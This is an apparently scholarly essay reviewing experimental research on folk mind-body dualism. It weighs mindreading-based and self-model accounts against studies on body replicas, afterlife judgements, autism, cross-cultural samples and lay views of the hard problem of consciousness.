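Someone can expect an experience to show up in a brain scan and still be a dualist. Descartes thought the mind acts on the brain through the pineal gland, so he would presumably have expected a change in the mind to come with a change in the brain. Modern property dualists also usually expect each kind of experience to accompany some kind of brain activity, but they think the experience is something more than that activity.

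The same goes for the explanatory gap. A person who asks why it hurts when certain nerve cells fire already accepts that something happens in the brain when she is in pain. She is asking why that activity comes with a feeling. The scan ratings therefore show whether people expect experience to be connected to the brain, but not whether that connection puzzles them.

The ratings may also partly reflect beliefs about scanners. Many people have seen pictures of a brain area "lighting up" as someone looks at something, but few have seen a scan showing a person's knowledge of optics. Berent defends the scan ratings on the grounds that they agree with other measures. In the fourth experiment, people who expected Mary's conscious experience to show up in a scan were more likely to expect non-epistemic traits in the replica, with a correlation of 0.36. But scan ratings were correlated almost as strongly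 with judgements that traits would survive death. A belief that experience is bodily can't explain that second correlation. Berent suspects that some people tend to say yes regardless of the question. When she controlled for this statistically, the replica judgements still accounted for a further 9% of the variation in scan ratings.

This is reasonable evidence that the scan question measures how closely people connect an experience with the body. But the replica question also measures only what people think comes along with a body, so neither question distinguishes people who think an experience *is* a brain process from those who think it depends on one.

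Asking whether Mary's experience is transformative raises a similar problem. Her case is a problem for physicalism only if she learns a new *fact*. Participants could call the experience transformative without thinking she learned any fact, just as they might say that climbing a mountain had changed someone. A more direct question would be whether Mary could have worked out what red looks like from everything she knew about the brain.

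Berent's 2024 paper also addresses zombies, which seem to have bodies like ours but no consciousness. On her account, consciousness seems non-physical in the zombie story because the story contrasts it with the body, while seeing seems physical in Mary's story because that story contrasts it with knowing. She argues that people's intuitions about consciousness can't be reliable evidence of what it is if they change with the story.

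The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why philosophers' zombies lack feelings rather than knowledge. A zombie can still answer questions, remember appointments and discuss colour science. People in the replica studies imagine nearly the opposite: they think a copy is more likely to keep the original's perceptions than its knowledge. If knowledge seems the least bodily part of the mind, a physical copy without knowledge should be the easiest to imagine. The mismatch may be partly because philosophers stipulate that a zombie behaves exactly like the original, which it couldn't do if it knew nothing. But Berent didn't ask about zombies in the five experiments, so we can't tell from them whether laypeople would find it easier to imagine a copy without feelings or one without knowledge.

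### What people think science can't explain

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked a question closer to the explanatory gap. In their first study, 317 people rated how much they agreed that science could one day fully explain each of 46 psychological phenomena, from reaching for objects to falling in love, and how uncomfortable that idea made them. Each participant then rated the phenomena on one of six characteristics, such as complexity or how much conscious control people have over them.

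The more a phenomenon seemed to involve "a subjective experience" that only the person having it can know, the less people thought that science could explain it. This was the strongest predictor of their judgments. People also thought phenomena were harder to explain if they seemed unique to humans or under conscious control. How complex a phenomenon seemed made almost no difference, so people weren't just judging that complicated things are hard to explain.

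But the strongest predictor combined several ideas, and a second study with 218 people separated them. One group rated whether each phenomenon feels like something to the person experiencing it. Another rated whether someone can know about it through introspection, and a third whether only the person experiencing it can truly know that it is happening. The last, privileged access, best predicted what people thought science couldn't explain. Having a subjective feel was also strongly correlated with these judgements, but it didn't improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the other two ratings. Because all three ratings were highly correlated, the results can't show which of them matters to people.

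Privileged access fits the self-model account better than Bloom's, because what only the owner of a mind can know has no special role in mindreading. *Is Some Science Off Limits?*, a Sinai and Synapses essay on these findings, similarly suggests that the everyday experience of being conscious may encourage the idea that falling in love is best known from the inside. But the belief objection also applies here. We seem to have privileged access to many of our beliefs, so if privileged access alone made a state seem inexplicable, beliefs should seem inexplicable too.

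People's ordering of the phenomena also differed from the one philosophers would expect. Participants in WCBE's *Science And The Mystery Of The Mind* (2017) thought science was much more likely to explain depth perception and the sense of touch than pride or love at first sight, yet perceptions are standard examples of phenomenal states. Participants may have taken depth perception to mean the ability to judge distances rather than what it is like to see something as far away. In the first four of the six studies, some items also asked whether science could explain *why* people do something, such as fall in love. Someone who doubts that it could may only think that love is unpredictable.

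Values may have mattered too. Across the 46 items, the less people thought science could explain a phenomenon, the more uncomfortable they felt about science explaining it, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two judgements. People also thought science was less likely to explain abilities that make humans exceptional. In a later study with 92 phenomena, privileged access and human exceptionalism each predicted people's judgements even when the researchers considered them together. The same was true among 299 Berkeley students who had taken four psychology courses on average, and students who had taken more courses were no more confident in science. Gottlieb concludes in *Can we explain the human mind and experience?* that people trust their first-person knowledge over science for highly personal experiences.

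The findings therefore support only part of what Chalmers and Papineau say. People associate the limits of science with what they can know only through introspection. But the studies don't show that people are more puzzled by sensations than by beliefs, and the results for depth perception and touch suggest that many sensations don't puzzle them much, at least when a questionnaire mentions them only briefly.

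### How people group mental capacities

Papineau and Chalmers both assume that pain and seeing red belong together, in contrast to belief, but ordinary people may group these states differently. In four studies reported in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) asked 1,442 US adults how capable various beings were of 40 things, including feeling pain, seeing and remembering. Most participants judged a single being, such as a beetle, a robot or a human infant. The researchers then looked for capacities that participants tended to attribute together.

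The mental states fell into three groups, labelled body, heart and mind. The body group included pain, hunger, tiredness and being conscious. The mind group included seeing, remembering, recognising someone and sensing temperatures. The heart group contained mostly social emotions and moral capacities, such as guilt and telling right from wrong. A reanalysis, *Emotions as the product of body and mind*, describes a hierarchy in which emotions depend on body and mind.

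Participants grouped pain with hunger and seeing with memory, while philosophers group pain with seeing. Berent's participants, by contrast, thought seeing was more bodily than knowledge. The use of robots may explain this difference. A robot with a camera and a hard disk can detect objects and store information, but people are unlikely to think it gets hungry. Participants may therefore have grouped seeing with remembering because robots can do both, whether or not the two seem equally physical.

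Chalmers also notes that many mental words can refer either to what a state does or to what it feels like, and that people more readily read "see" in the first sense than "pain." He thinks this explains why, in a study by Sytsma and Machery, people were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. Berent's story about Mary clearly describes an experience of red, unlike a questionnaire item that just says "seeing things."

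The word "belief" is ambiguous too. Weisman and colleagues were surprised to find "holding beliefs" in the heart group, and suspect that participants took it to mean having moral or personal convictions. A survey question about whether beliefs seem physical might therefore measure how people think about someone's religion. It would be better to test the belief objection by asking about an ordinary belief, such as that the shop closes at six.

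### Where a toothache is and why it hurts

The two orderings can both be right, because a state can seem bodily and still seem hard to explain physically. A toothache seems to be in a tooth. Most people expect a dentist to find something wrong there, and few would expect the toothache to continue after death. Yet someone who knows everything about the tooth and the nerve can still wonder why it hurts. A belief that the shop closes at six doesn't seem to be anywhere in particular, and people might expect to keep their beliefs after death. But they may find it easy to accept that a brain could store the closing time, since a notebook can too.

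This fits the distinction between the separable self and the explanatory gap. Berent's replica and afterlife questions are about what could be separated from the body. Papineau and Chalmers are mainly interested in what seems impossible to identify with a brain process or explain by one. Berent's results count against Papineau's claim if it is about intuitions of separability, but don't test it if it is about intuitions of an explanatory gap.

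The belief objection gives some reason to think that the two-systems account explains the first kind of intuition and the self-model account the second. It seems to be a serious problem for Bloom's account as an explanation of the gap, but much less of one for his explanation of why people can imagine swapping bodies. However, his account doesn't predict that knowledge will seem *less* bodily than perception, because mindreading covers both. He could add that folk physics gives people some understanding of perception. They can see that closing someone's eyes or standing in her way stops her from seeing, but nothing so visible stops her from knowing something.

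The self-model account can also explain this ordering. A self-model might represent a pain as in a particular place and a sight as from a particular viewpoint, but represent a belief without any location. That would make beliefs seem less bodily even to someone who had never thought about other people's minds. Berent's ordering therefore doesn't favour either account. Chalmers's ordering would favour the self-model account, but the evidence for it is still mostly the testimony of philosophers.

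A direct test would ask the same people whether states such as a toothache, seeing red and thinking that the shop closes at six could survive the death of the body, and whether a complete description of the brain would leave anything about each state unexplained. If the two intuitions have different sources, people should rate the belief as the most likely to survive death and the least likely to be left partly unexplained. If both intuitions come from mindreading alone, the states should score about the same on each question. Berent and Sansiveri's sorting task could provide an implicit version of the first question if it used words for aches and words for beliefs instead of words for the mind in general.

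## Whether knowing one's own mind uses a separate mechanism

The two-systems account traces dualism to mindreading, and the self-model account traces it to introspection. They are rivals only if people know their own minds in a different way from other people's. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people mostly find out what they believe in much the same way as they find out what others believe, by interpreting evidence, though they have more evidence about themselves. If he is right, a person's model of her own mind is largely a product of her mindreading, and evidence that dualism depends on either the model or mindreading will usually be evidence that it depends on both.

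### Mindreading turned on oneself

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argues that the mindreading system receives perceptions, mental images and the words we say silently to ourselves, but has no direct access to our beliefs, intentions or decisions. I can therefore recognise without interpretation that I am seeing red, but to learn that I have decided to leave a party, I have to interpret evidence such as the words "time to go" in my head and the fact that I am looking for my coat. I interpret this evidence so quickly that I seem to know my decision directly.

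His main evidence is that people make mistakes about themselves without noticing. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga showed the instruction "walk" only to the right half of one such patient's brain, and the patient stood up. The left half, which controls speech, hadn't received the instruction. When Gazzaniga asked the patient why he had stood up, he said he was going to get a Coke. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered.

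These people interpreted their own behaviour and took the result for self-knowledge, but that doesn't show that everyone always does so. The patient had lost a connection that a dedicated introspective mechanism might need, so he may have fallen back on guessing. The shoppers knew which stockings they preferred and were wrong only about why. The mistakes better support the weaker claim that people can't always tell whether they are introspecting or interpreting.

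Carruthers's view could help Bloom's account meet the belief objection. If the mindreading system receives pains and colours directly but has to infer beliefs, it might represent a toothache as present and a belief as something that explains what a person says and does. But this difference exists only in one's own case, because people also have to infer other people's toothaches. The explanation would then depend on how people represent their own sensations, as the self-model account proposes.

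### Hidden assumptions about minds

In *How Mindreading Might Mislead Cognitive Science* (2020), Carruthers argues that assumptions built into mindreading bias even scientists. One is the Cartesian assumption that minds are transparent to themselves, so that a person is always right about whether she is angry, for example. This assumption could be useful to a mindreading system even though it is false. Taking a person's word that she is angry is usually enough to predict what she will do, and working out whether she might be wrong about herself would take more effort and seldom improve the prediction. Carruthers thinks that mindreading also encourages a tacit dualism, which then influences scientific debates about phenomenal consciousness.

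Both accounts have to explain why people would treat missing information about a state's physical properties as information that it has none. The transparency assumption may help, because someone who assumes that minds know their own states will tend to trust that introspection has missed nothing. Mindreading might therefore produce the sense of revelation that the self-model account has trouble explaining.

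The assumption that people are infallible about which mental states they are in would not supply all of revelation, which is about what those states are. Someone could be infallible about whether they are in pain and still have no idea what pain consists of. The belief objection also applies, because the assumption covers beliefs as well as pains.

### One attention schema for oneself and others

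Graziano reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. With Sabine Kastner, he proposed in *Human Consciousness and Its Relationship to Social Neuroscience* (2011) that we use the same machinery to work out what other people are aware of and what we ourselves are aware of. If I see you staring at a cup, representing you as aware of it helps me predict that you may reach for it. I don't need to know how your brain gives priority to signals from the cup. Graziano and Kastner think I apply the same simplified description to myself.

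Part of their evidence is hemispatial neglect, a condition in which people stop noticing things on one side, usually the left. It often follows damage around the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that is also active when people think about other minds. But this region is active in many tasks, so the overlap might be a coincidence. Similarly, Friedman and Jack link the default mode network to understanding both oneself and others, but a network that large could contain a separate mechanism for each.

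Kelly and colleagues, including Graziano, ran a more precise test in 2014. They scanned participants who were judging what a cartoon face was aware of, and found the sites in the temporoparietal junction that became active. Briefly disrupting those sites with a magnetic pulse affected how well participants detected visual stimuli, while disrupting nearby sites had no significant effect. The researchers concluded only that the mechanisms may partly overlap. The pulse might also have interfered with attention itself, without affecting any model of attention.

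Later work on how people represent each other's attention makes it harder to explain dualism with the schema. Guterstam and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge how far a paper tube could lean before it fell. The participants' judgements were slightly biased, as if a face looking at the tube were gently pushing on it. The bias disappeared when the face wore a blindfold, and it occurred even in people who didn't believe that eyes emit anything. This suggests that we tacitly represent another person's gaze as a beam that travels through space and pushes on objects. These are physical properties, even though the beam is imaginary, so if people use the same schema for their own awareness, something else has to explain why awareness seems non-physical.

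### Cases in which the two abilities come apart

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in *Mindreading* (2003) that people have a dedicated mechanism for knowing their own minds. They pointed out that it could be very simple, since it would only have to take a belief, such as that it is raining, and produce the further belief that I believe it is raining. It would not need to interpret behaviour. If the mechanism exists, some people should be able to introspect well while struggling to read other minds, or the reverse.

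Nichols and Stich thought that autistic people had good introspection but poor mindreading. In a study by Hurlburt, Happé and Frith (1994), three adults with Asperger syndrome carried a beeper and noted what was in their minds whenever it sounded. They could do this, and mostly described visual images. Carruthers answers that these adults had some capacity for mindreading, which they could have used on themselves. His theory also allows people to recognise images without interpretation.

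As an example of the reverse pattern, Nichols and Stich cited people with schizophrenia who feel that someone else is putting thoughts into their heads, which looks like a failure to keep track of one's own thinking. But people with schizophrenia also tend to do worse on tests of mindreading, so this example doesn't clearly separate the two abilities either.

Some of the best evidence against a fully separate mechanism comes from Nicholson and colleagues (2021), a group that included Carruthers. Autistic children and adolescents were less accurate than others at judging their own performance on a task. Non-autistic adults became less accurate at this when they also had to do a second task that required mindreading, and the researchers used other second tasks to control for distraction. But judging whether I answered a question correctly isn't much like noticing a toothache. I might be able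 to register pain without mindreading, even if I need it to think of myself as someone who could be wrong.

A compromise seems more plausible to me than either extreme. People may have a dedicated source of information about their own sensations but use the same concepts to describe their own states and other people's. Berent's research and the self-model account would then be compatible, and the source of information could be impaired while the concepts stayed intact.

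### What each account predicts about individuals

If dualism comes from mindreading, people who are worse at mindreading should be weaker dualists. Berent and Sansiveri derive this prediction from the conflict between Bloom's two systems, because a weaker mindreading system should conflict less with folk physics.

If dualism comes from a self-model, it should vary with how people introspect, even among people who read other minds equally well, but the direction is harder to predict. Someone who hardly registers her own feelings may be a weaker dualist because she has fewer puzzling states to report. But someone whose introspection told her more about how her feelings arise might also find them less puzzling. A proponent of the self-model account needs to choose between these predictions before seeing the results. If Carruthers is right, introspection and the ability to read other minds should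 largely go together, so it will be difficult to find people who have one without the other.

### Autism

Many psychologists think that autism impairs mindreading. In Nautilus' *Why do people believe in ghost stories*, Berent explains that autistic people rely less on intuition and more on reasoning to understand what others think. She and her colleagues Rachel Theodore and E. Valencia therefore predicted that autistic people would be weaker dualists.

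Neuroscience News' *The Idea That Mind and Body Are Separate Is Natural* describes four experiments published in 2022. Autistic participants were more likely than controls to say that a person's psychological traits would appear in a replica of her body. Controls, but not autistic participants, thought that a person's thoughts would survive death. Autistic participants were also more inclined to think that psychological traits are innate. In the last experiment, which involved only non-autistic people, those who had more difficulty with mindreading leaned further towards physicalism.

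Someone who tends to say yes to everything will look like a physicalist on the replica question but like a dualist on the afterlife question. Autistic participants looked more physicalist on both, which a tendency to say yes would not by itself explain.

But a person can give physicalist answers and still have the dualist intuition. In her 2023 study, Berent told participants that the replica preserves every aspect of the body and brain. Anyone who takes this literally, and knows that the brain stores knowledge, should conclude that the replica will have the original's knowledge. If autistic people rely more on explicit reasoning, as Berent suggests, they may be more likely to work this out. Giving autistic people the sorting task that Berent and Sansiveri used would help test this, because it would leave them less time to reason explicitly.

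Religion also complicates the afterlife question. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, a 2022 review, reports that people who score high on the autism spectrum tend to believe less in a personal god, and that a large cross-cultural study replicated this finding. People who think less about God may also have thought less about what survives death.

Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) presents the autism study as showing that mindreading is responsible for dualism. The following year, Berent herself concluded more cautiously that the association doesn't establish causation.

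### Men, women and mindreading

Berent also compared men and women, because women do slightly better on average in many tests of mindreading. In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, 240 native English speakers answered the replica and afterlife questions about the same kinds of traits as in her other studies. They then read 20 short stories and quickly judged whether a character held a certain belief. In one story, Lisa leaves Jacob asleep on the beach and he goes for a swim, so she wrongly believes he is still asleep.

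Men were more likely than women to say that knowledge and beliefs would appear in the replica, with odds about 2.7 times as high in Berent's statistical model. For actions and emotions, the sexes didn't differ significantly. On the afterlife question, men's odds of saying that a trait would survive were about half of women's, regardless of the kind of trait.

Men were also slightly less accurate about the characters' beliefs. Across the sample, people who were more accurate tended to have higher dualism scores. The correlation of 0.24 is statistically reliable but small, with accuracy accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores.

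Even this may be partly an artefact. Berent calculated the dualism score by comparing each person's answers about knowledge and beliefs with their answers about actions and emotions. A consistent physicalist gives the same answers for both and scores about zero. Someone who isn't paying attention and answers at random also scores about zero, and will do badly on the stories too. A few such participants could produce a positive correlation even if mindreading had no effect on dualism. Berent excluded outliers, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. A comparison task with equally demanding stories about machines or weather would show whether mindreading in particular matters.

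The main analyses also don't test whether the difference in mindreading explains the difference in dualism. Men and women differ in other relevant ways. For example, women in many Western countries are more religious on average, which might explain why the female participants expected more to survive death.

In another experiment, with 242 people, men were more likely than women to judge that psychological traits are innate. Berent had predicted this because people who think of knowledge as separate from the body should doubt that it could be inborn. But 94 of the women were students from her university's psychology department, whereas most of the men came from an online recruitment site, so the difference may have more to do with studying psychology than with sex.

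### A study of self-injury

The most recent evidence comes from Berent, Boccagno and Hooley (2026), in *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*. They compared 47 young adults who had repeatedly injured themselves without suicidal intent with 52 who had never done so. None were diagnosed as autistic, but they all completed a questionnaire measuring autistic traits, and the researchers divided the sample at the median score.

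People with more autistic traits again gave more physicalist answers, especially about thoughts. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers describe the study as exploratory. But among the 52 controls, averaging over both kinds of trait, the gap between replica and afterlife answers was almost the same for people with more autistic traits as for people with fewer (0.97 and 0.94 on the model's scale). The difference was largest among people with a less severe history of self-injury, and one of the two groups compared there had only nine members. I wouldn't count this as a successful replication of the autism result.

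Berent and colleagues propose that dualism helps people to recognise their own emotions. The bodily signals of anger and hunger are similar, so a person who sharply distinguishes mind from body may find it easier to tell that she is angry. The self-model account could explain the association between weaker dualism and difficulty identifying emotions the other way round. People who represent their emotions less clearly would have less that seems non-physical to them, and so would be weaker dualists.

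To look for such an association, the researchers asked participants why they injured themselves. Among 22 people with more severe histories, those with more physicalist intuitions were less likely to endorse social reasons, such as bonding with peers. The correlation was −0.55 after the researchers controlled for mindreading and autistic traits. Such a result could separate introspection from mindreading, but endorsing fewer reasons is only an indirect sign of poor introspection. If poor introspection were responsible, the link should be stronger for reasons that concern a person's own feelings, but it was weaker (−0.42) and didn't survive correction for multiple tests. The link with social reasons was no longer significant when the researchers included one participant they had excluded as inattentive.

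### Questionnaires about belief

Larger studies have mostly asked people what they explicitly believe. Willard and Norenzayan (2013), in *Cognitive biases explain religious belief, paranormal belief, and belief in life's purpose*, used a path model, a statistical method that compares how well different chains of influence among several measures fit the data. The best-fitting chain was one in which a tendency to think about other minds leads to dualism, which leads to religious and paranormal belief. But this comparison can't show that the tendency to think about other minds came first in anyone's life.

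Other studies raise doubts about the chain. Science on Religion's *Knowledge confusion predicts belief in the religious and paranormal* (2015) summarises a study in which empathy had no significant link to "ontological confusions", errors such as attributing mental properties to physical things, though these confusions did predict supernatural beliefs. *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers* (2017) reports no difference in mindreading skill between believers in supernatural agents and non-believers. Neither result is directly about dualism, but both weaken the case that individual differences in mindreading strongly influence what people believe about spirits.

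A Finnish survey also poses a problem for the two-systems account. In *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013) asked 850 people about their views on mind and body. They found that dualism helped to explain why people with more ontological confusions held more religious and paranormal beliefs. So people who mix up the mental and the physical tended to be more dualist. If dualism comes from keeping two kinds of reasoning apart, one might expect the strongest dualists to be the people who keep them furthest apart. Bloom could answer that the survey measured considered opinions, and that someone may believe in souls because she was brought up to, whatever her intuitions.

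### Psychopathy

Jack's version of the two-systems account makes a different prediction because he separates two kinds of social thinking. In *Why Do You Believe in God?* (2016), he and his colleagues distinguish mentalizing, which they think is impaired in autism, from moral concern, which they think is impaired in psychopathy. Moral concern is close to what he calls the phenomenal stance elsewhere. If that stance makes consciousness puzzling, people with psychopathic traits should be less puzzled by it, even if they are good at working out what others believe and want. Autistic people who care about others' feelings should be as puzzled as other people.

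The studies in that paper found that people with more moral concern were more likely to believe in God or a universal spirit when the researchers controlled for analytic thinking. This does not test the prediction directly, because a person can believe in God without finding it strange that brains feel pain, and religious communities may encourage moral concern. A proper test would ask people who differ in psychopathic traits whether a complete account of the brain would explain why a burn hurts.

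Berent's results on autism don't refute Jack, because they are clearest for knowledge and beliefs. These belong to the intentional stance, and Jack doesn't claim that this stance conflicts with thinking about mechanisms. Both Jack and Berent could be right if autistic people were as puzzled about pain as others but less inclined to expect that thoughts survive death.

### Why autism doesn't decide between the accounts

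Berent's argument from autism assumes that autistic people differ from others in mindreading and are otherwise similar in the respects that matter. Both assumptions are open to doubt. *Autism and the Sensory Disruption of Social Experience* describes a prominent idea in mindreading research, that autistic people lack access to their own mental states as well as to other people's. If so, the self-model account can also predict that they will be weaker dualists, because a person whose self-model contained less about her own thoughts would have less reason to think of them as separate from her body.

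Autistic people may also differ in how they represent their bodies. The review *The active self in autism* reports differences in memory for information about oneself, in self-recognition and in susceptibility to illusions about which body parts are one's own. Any of these differences could affect how someone answers a question about a replica of her body, without involving other people's minds.

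The evidence that autistic people are poor mindreaders is weaker than Berent's argument requires. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) list well-known findings that other researchers failed to replicate. They add that different mindreading tests often give inconsistent results, which makes it unclear what any of them measures. In *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults* (2024), a preregistered study, autistic adults made fewer mistakes than non-autistic adults. They were especially quick and accurate when the right answer matched their own view of the situation, and the researchers suggest that autistic adults think about others' beliefs in a way more closely tied to their own experience.

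Researchers could separate the accounts by measuring alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Around half of autistic people have it, compared with about one in twenty non-autistic people. If weaker dualism comes from weaker introspection, it should appear mainly in people with alexithymia, whether or not they are autistic. If it comes from weaker mindreading, alexithymia should make little difference among people matched for mindreading. Carruthers would expect such matching to be difficult for beliefs and intentions, but less so for sensations, which he thinks people can recognise without interpretation.

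The choice of questions would matter as much as the choice of participants. A high score on Berent's tasks need not mean that someone gives mostly dualist answers. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett et al. found the usual difference between kinds of trait in six populations, although most answers were not dualist. The tasks also concern the separable self, not the explanatory gap, so an autistic person with alexithymia might score low and still be puzzled by how a physical process could give rise to pain, or score high and see no puzzle.

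## How widespread the intuitions are and what that can show

If children and adults in very different societies share an intuition, they probably didn't all get it from one culture's philosophy. Researchers have therefore looked for dualism in Vancouver, on a remote Fijian island, in the Brazilian Amazon and elsewhere. The results depend on which intuition they tested. Many people can make sense of a self moving from one body to another, but they disagree about whether anything survives death, and in some surveys most people saw no hard problem of consciousness.

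### Following a person from one body to another

Chudek, McNamara and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism*, showed an animation to 180 Canadian children aged 2 to 10, and to 42 children and 38 adults on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The main character, Penny, is a pentagon who likes cake. In the last scene, she can't fit through a gap in the wall between her and a cake, so she gives up and stops moving. A small triangle nearby then starts moving, looks towards the cake and goes through the gap. The experimenter asks participants to point to Penny. Those who point to the triangle seem to think that she has changed bodies.

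The proportion who did so ranged from 10% in the version where Penny moved away from the triangle before she stopped to 70% in the version where she moved towards it, her eyes disappeared, and a pair of eyes appeared on the triangle. For comparison, 4.4% of participants pointed to something other than the pentagon in an earlier scene that gave them little reason to. Transferring a bow tie instead of the eyes had no significant effect.

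If people learn dualism from Western culture, older Canadian children should see more switches than younger ones, and Fijians with more Western schooling should see more than those with less. But age had no significant effect, and each additional year of schooling lowered a Fijian's odds of seeing a switch by about 20%. Fijian children were also more likely than Canadian children to see a switch when the eyes stayed where they were. This is strong evidence that the villagers didn't get their dualism from a tradition that goes back to Descartes. It is weaker evidence against learning in general, because children on Yasawa might hear about spirits from their elders, and schooling might weaken that tradition.

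The answers may also have nothing to do with an immaterial mind. Eyes are part of a body, so participants who pointed to the triangle may have followed the eyes, as we might think that a person goes wherever her brain goes. The bow tie shows that participants didn't follow every moving object, but it doesn't rule out this explanation because it isn't a body part. The effect of the eyes was also significant only in Vancouver, though the Fijian sample may have been too small to reveal it.

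Cohen and colleagues (2011) asked people in the United Kingdom and on Marajó, an island at the mouth of the Amazon, how far various abilities depend on a working body. The two groups sorted the abilities in much the same way. Chudek and colleagues cite this as evidence that intuitions about disembodied minds are similar across societies. But people everywhere can observe that eating requires a mouth, while remembering has no visible organ, so they might agree about which abilities need a body without sharing any belief that minds can exist without bodies.

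Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the copy was more likely to share the original's physical features than its memories. They also thought a hamster's memories were less likely to be copied than a digital camera's pictures. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, mentions a stronger claim in this literature, that people don't attribute conscious states to duplicated hamsters at all.

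A child could deny that the copy has the memories without being a dualist. To remember being tickled, a hamster has to have been tickled, and the copy didn't exist then. A picture in a copied camera doesn't raise this problem, because it is the same picture whichever camera took it. A study could avoid the problem by asking whether the copy would come when someone called the original's name, since that requires only the right information in the copy's brain.

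### What people expect to survive death

In Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about the afterlife* (2025), many adults across the countries surveyed said there is definitely or probably life after death. But people may say this because their religion teaches it, so psychologists often describe a death and ask which of the dead person's or animal's states continue.

Bering and Bjorklund (2004) told children aged 4 to 12 about an alligator eating a mouse. The oldest children were more likely to say that the dead mouse still had thoughts and feelings than that it was still hungry, while the youngest were equally likely to say either. This isn't what one would expect if children start out as dualists, though the youngest may not have understood death.

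Rita Astuti and Paul Harris (2008) asked similar questions in a part of rural Madagascar where people honour their ancestors. Seven-year-olds consistently said that both bodily and mental processes stop at death. Adults also said that most processes stop, but they were more likely than children to say that the dead still know and remember things, especially when the story was about ancestral practices rather than a corpse. Here the dualist pattern was clearer in people who had lived with the tradition longer.

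The largest study of this kind is by Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, who surveyed 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother has died. In one version a doctor tells Bill that she is dead, and in the other a priest, or another suitable religious authority, tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered yes or no to six questions about her. The percentages who said yes, averaged over both versions, varied a great deal by question and country:

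| Can or does she still… | All 24 countries | China | India | US | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feel hungry? | 5 | 11 | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| have a functioning brain? | 11 | 27 | 42 | 9 | 7 |
| hear Bill's voice? | 33 | 34 | 52 | 43 | 17 |
| know his favourite food? | 42 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 21 |
| want to talk to him? | 42 | 63 | 59 | 52 | 18 |
| love him? | 59 | 82 | 73 | 69 | 28 |

One version of the abstract of *Does she still love and feel hungry?* calls "intuitive materialism" the norm across cultures and attributes dualism to culturally acquired beliefs. In another version, Hoogeveen and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the same results that materialist beliefs and the belief that mental states continue are both widespread.

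The numbers fit the cautious summary better. Answering no to all six questions was the most common pattern overall and in 19 of the 24 countries. But only 39% of participants answered this way, and the rest thought that at least one state continued. Participants were also more likely to say that wanting, knowing and loving continue than to say that hunger, hearing and a functioning brain do, and the data favoured a statistical model in which this difference exists in every country.

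This difference may not reveal dualism. Everyone knows that hunger involves the stomach, but people who don't know what love depends on may be less sure that it stops after death. Participants may also have felt that it would be unkind to say the grandmother no longer loves Bill. Even a confident materialist might tell a grieving child that his grandmother still loves him.

Implicit dualism should also appear in people who explicitly reject an afterlife. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Bering in which more than half of such people said that some emotions and knowledge continue after death. In the 24 countries, about a quarter of participants rejected an afterlife, and only about 23% of that group said that any state continued. Some of them had read that the grandmother was with God, which should have made them more likely to say that a state continued. Far more participants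 did the opposite, professing at least some belief in an afterlife but saying that all six states had stopped.

H. Clark Barrett and colleagues obtained a similar result in six populations, including non-Western societies. *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* proposes that people judge by default that mental states end with the body. On this view, evolved psychology makes dualism *possible*, and people adopt it when something encourages them to.

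Context makes some difference. In the 24-country study, participants were an estimated 9.8% more likely to say that a state continued if they read the priest's version. *Does the body survive death* (Watson-Jones et al., 2016) compared the United States with Vanuatu, an island nation in the South Pacific. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, a religious story made Americans more likely to say that bodily and mental processes continue, while in Vanuatu it mostly affected answers about bodily processes. A religious setting can therefore remind people of an afterlife in which the dead have bodies, and answers that reflect such an afterlife aren't evidence that people separate mind from body.

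### Whether people see a hard problem

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz asked directly whether people find consciousness hard to explain, which none of the studies above did. Philosophers often contrast pain with water, since it seems easy to accept that water is just H2O but hard to accept that pain is just brain activity. Díaz told 58 people about research linking pain to activity in one part of the brain, and about research on the chemistry of water. They then rated two statements about each from 1 to 6.

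For pain, 81% of participants agreed that the brain activity fully explains its properties, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain "is just" that activity. Their average ratings for pain didn't differ significantly from those for water.

The description of the research may have encouraged these answers, because it told participants that the brain activity "determines" whether a pain throbs or stabs. Díaz ran a second study with 64 people, some of whom read no description. Again, 81% agreed that brain activity explains pain and 77% that pain is just brain activity, and how much information they were given made no significant difference. This time participants agreed more strongly about water than about pain, as philosophers would expect. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that people especially resist identifying pain with brain activity, but it shows that a person can feel some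 resistance and still agree.

In a third study, 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that scholars have debated their relationship for centuries. Agreement fell to 47% for explanation and 57% for identity. Díaz then looked at people's reasons for rejecting the identity. Fifteen participants, a quarter of the group, wrote something like "pain is more than just neural activity". Fifteen wrote that the science was incomplete or poor, and four participants gave both kinds of reason. The people who sorted the answers often disagreed, so these counts are rough.

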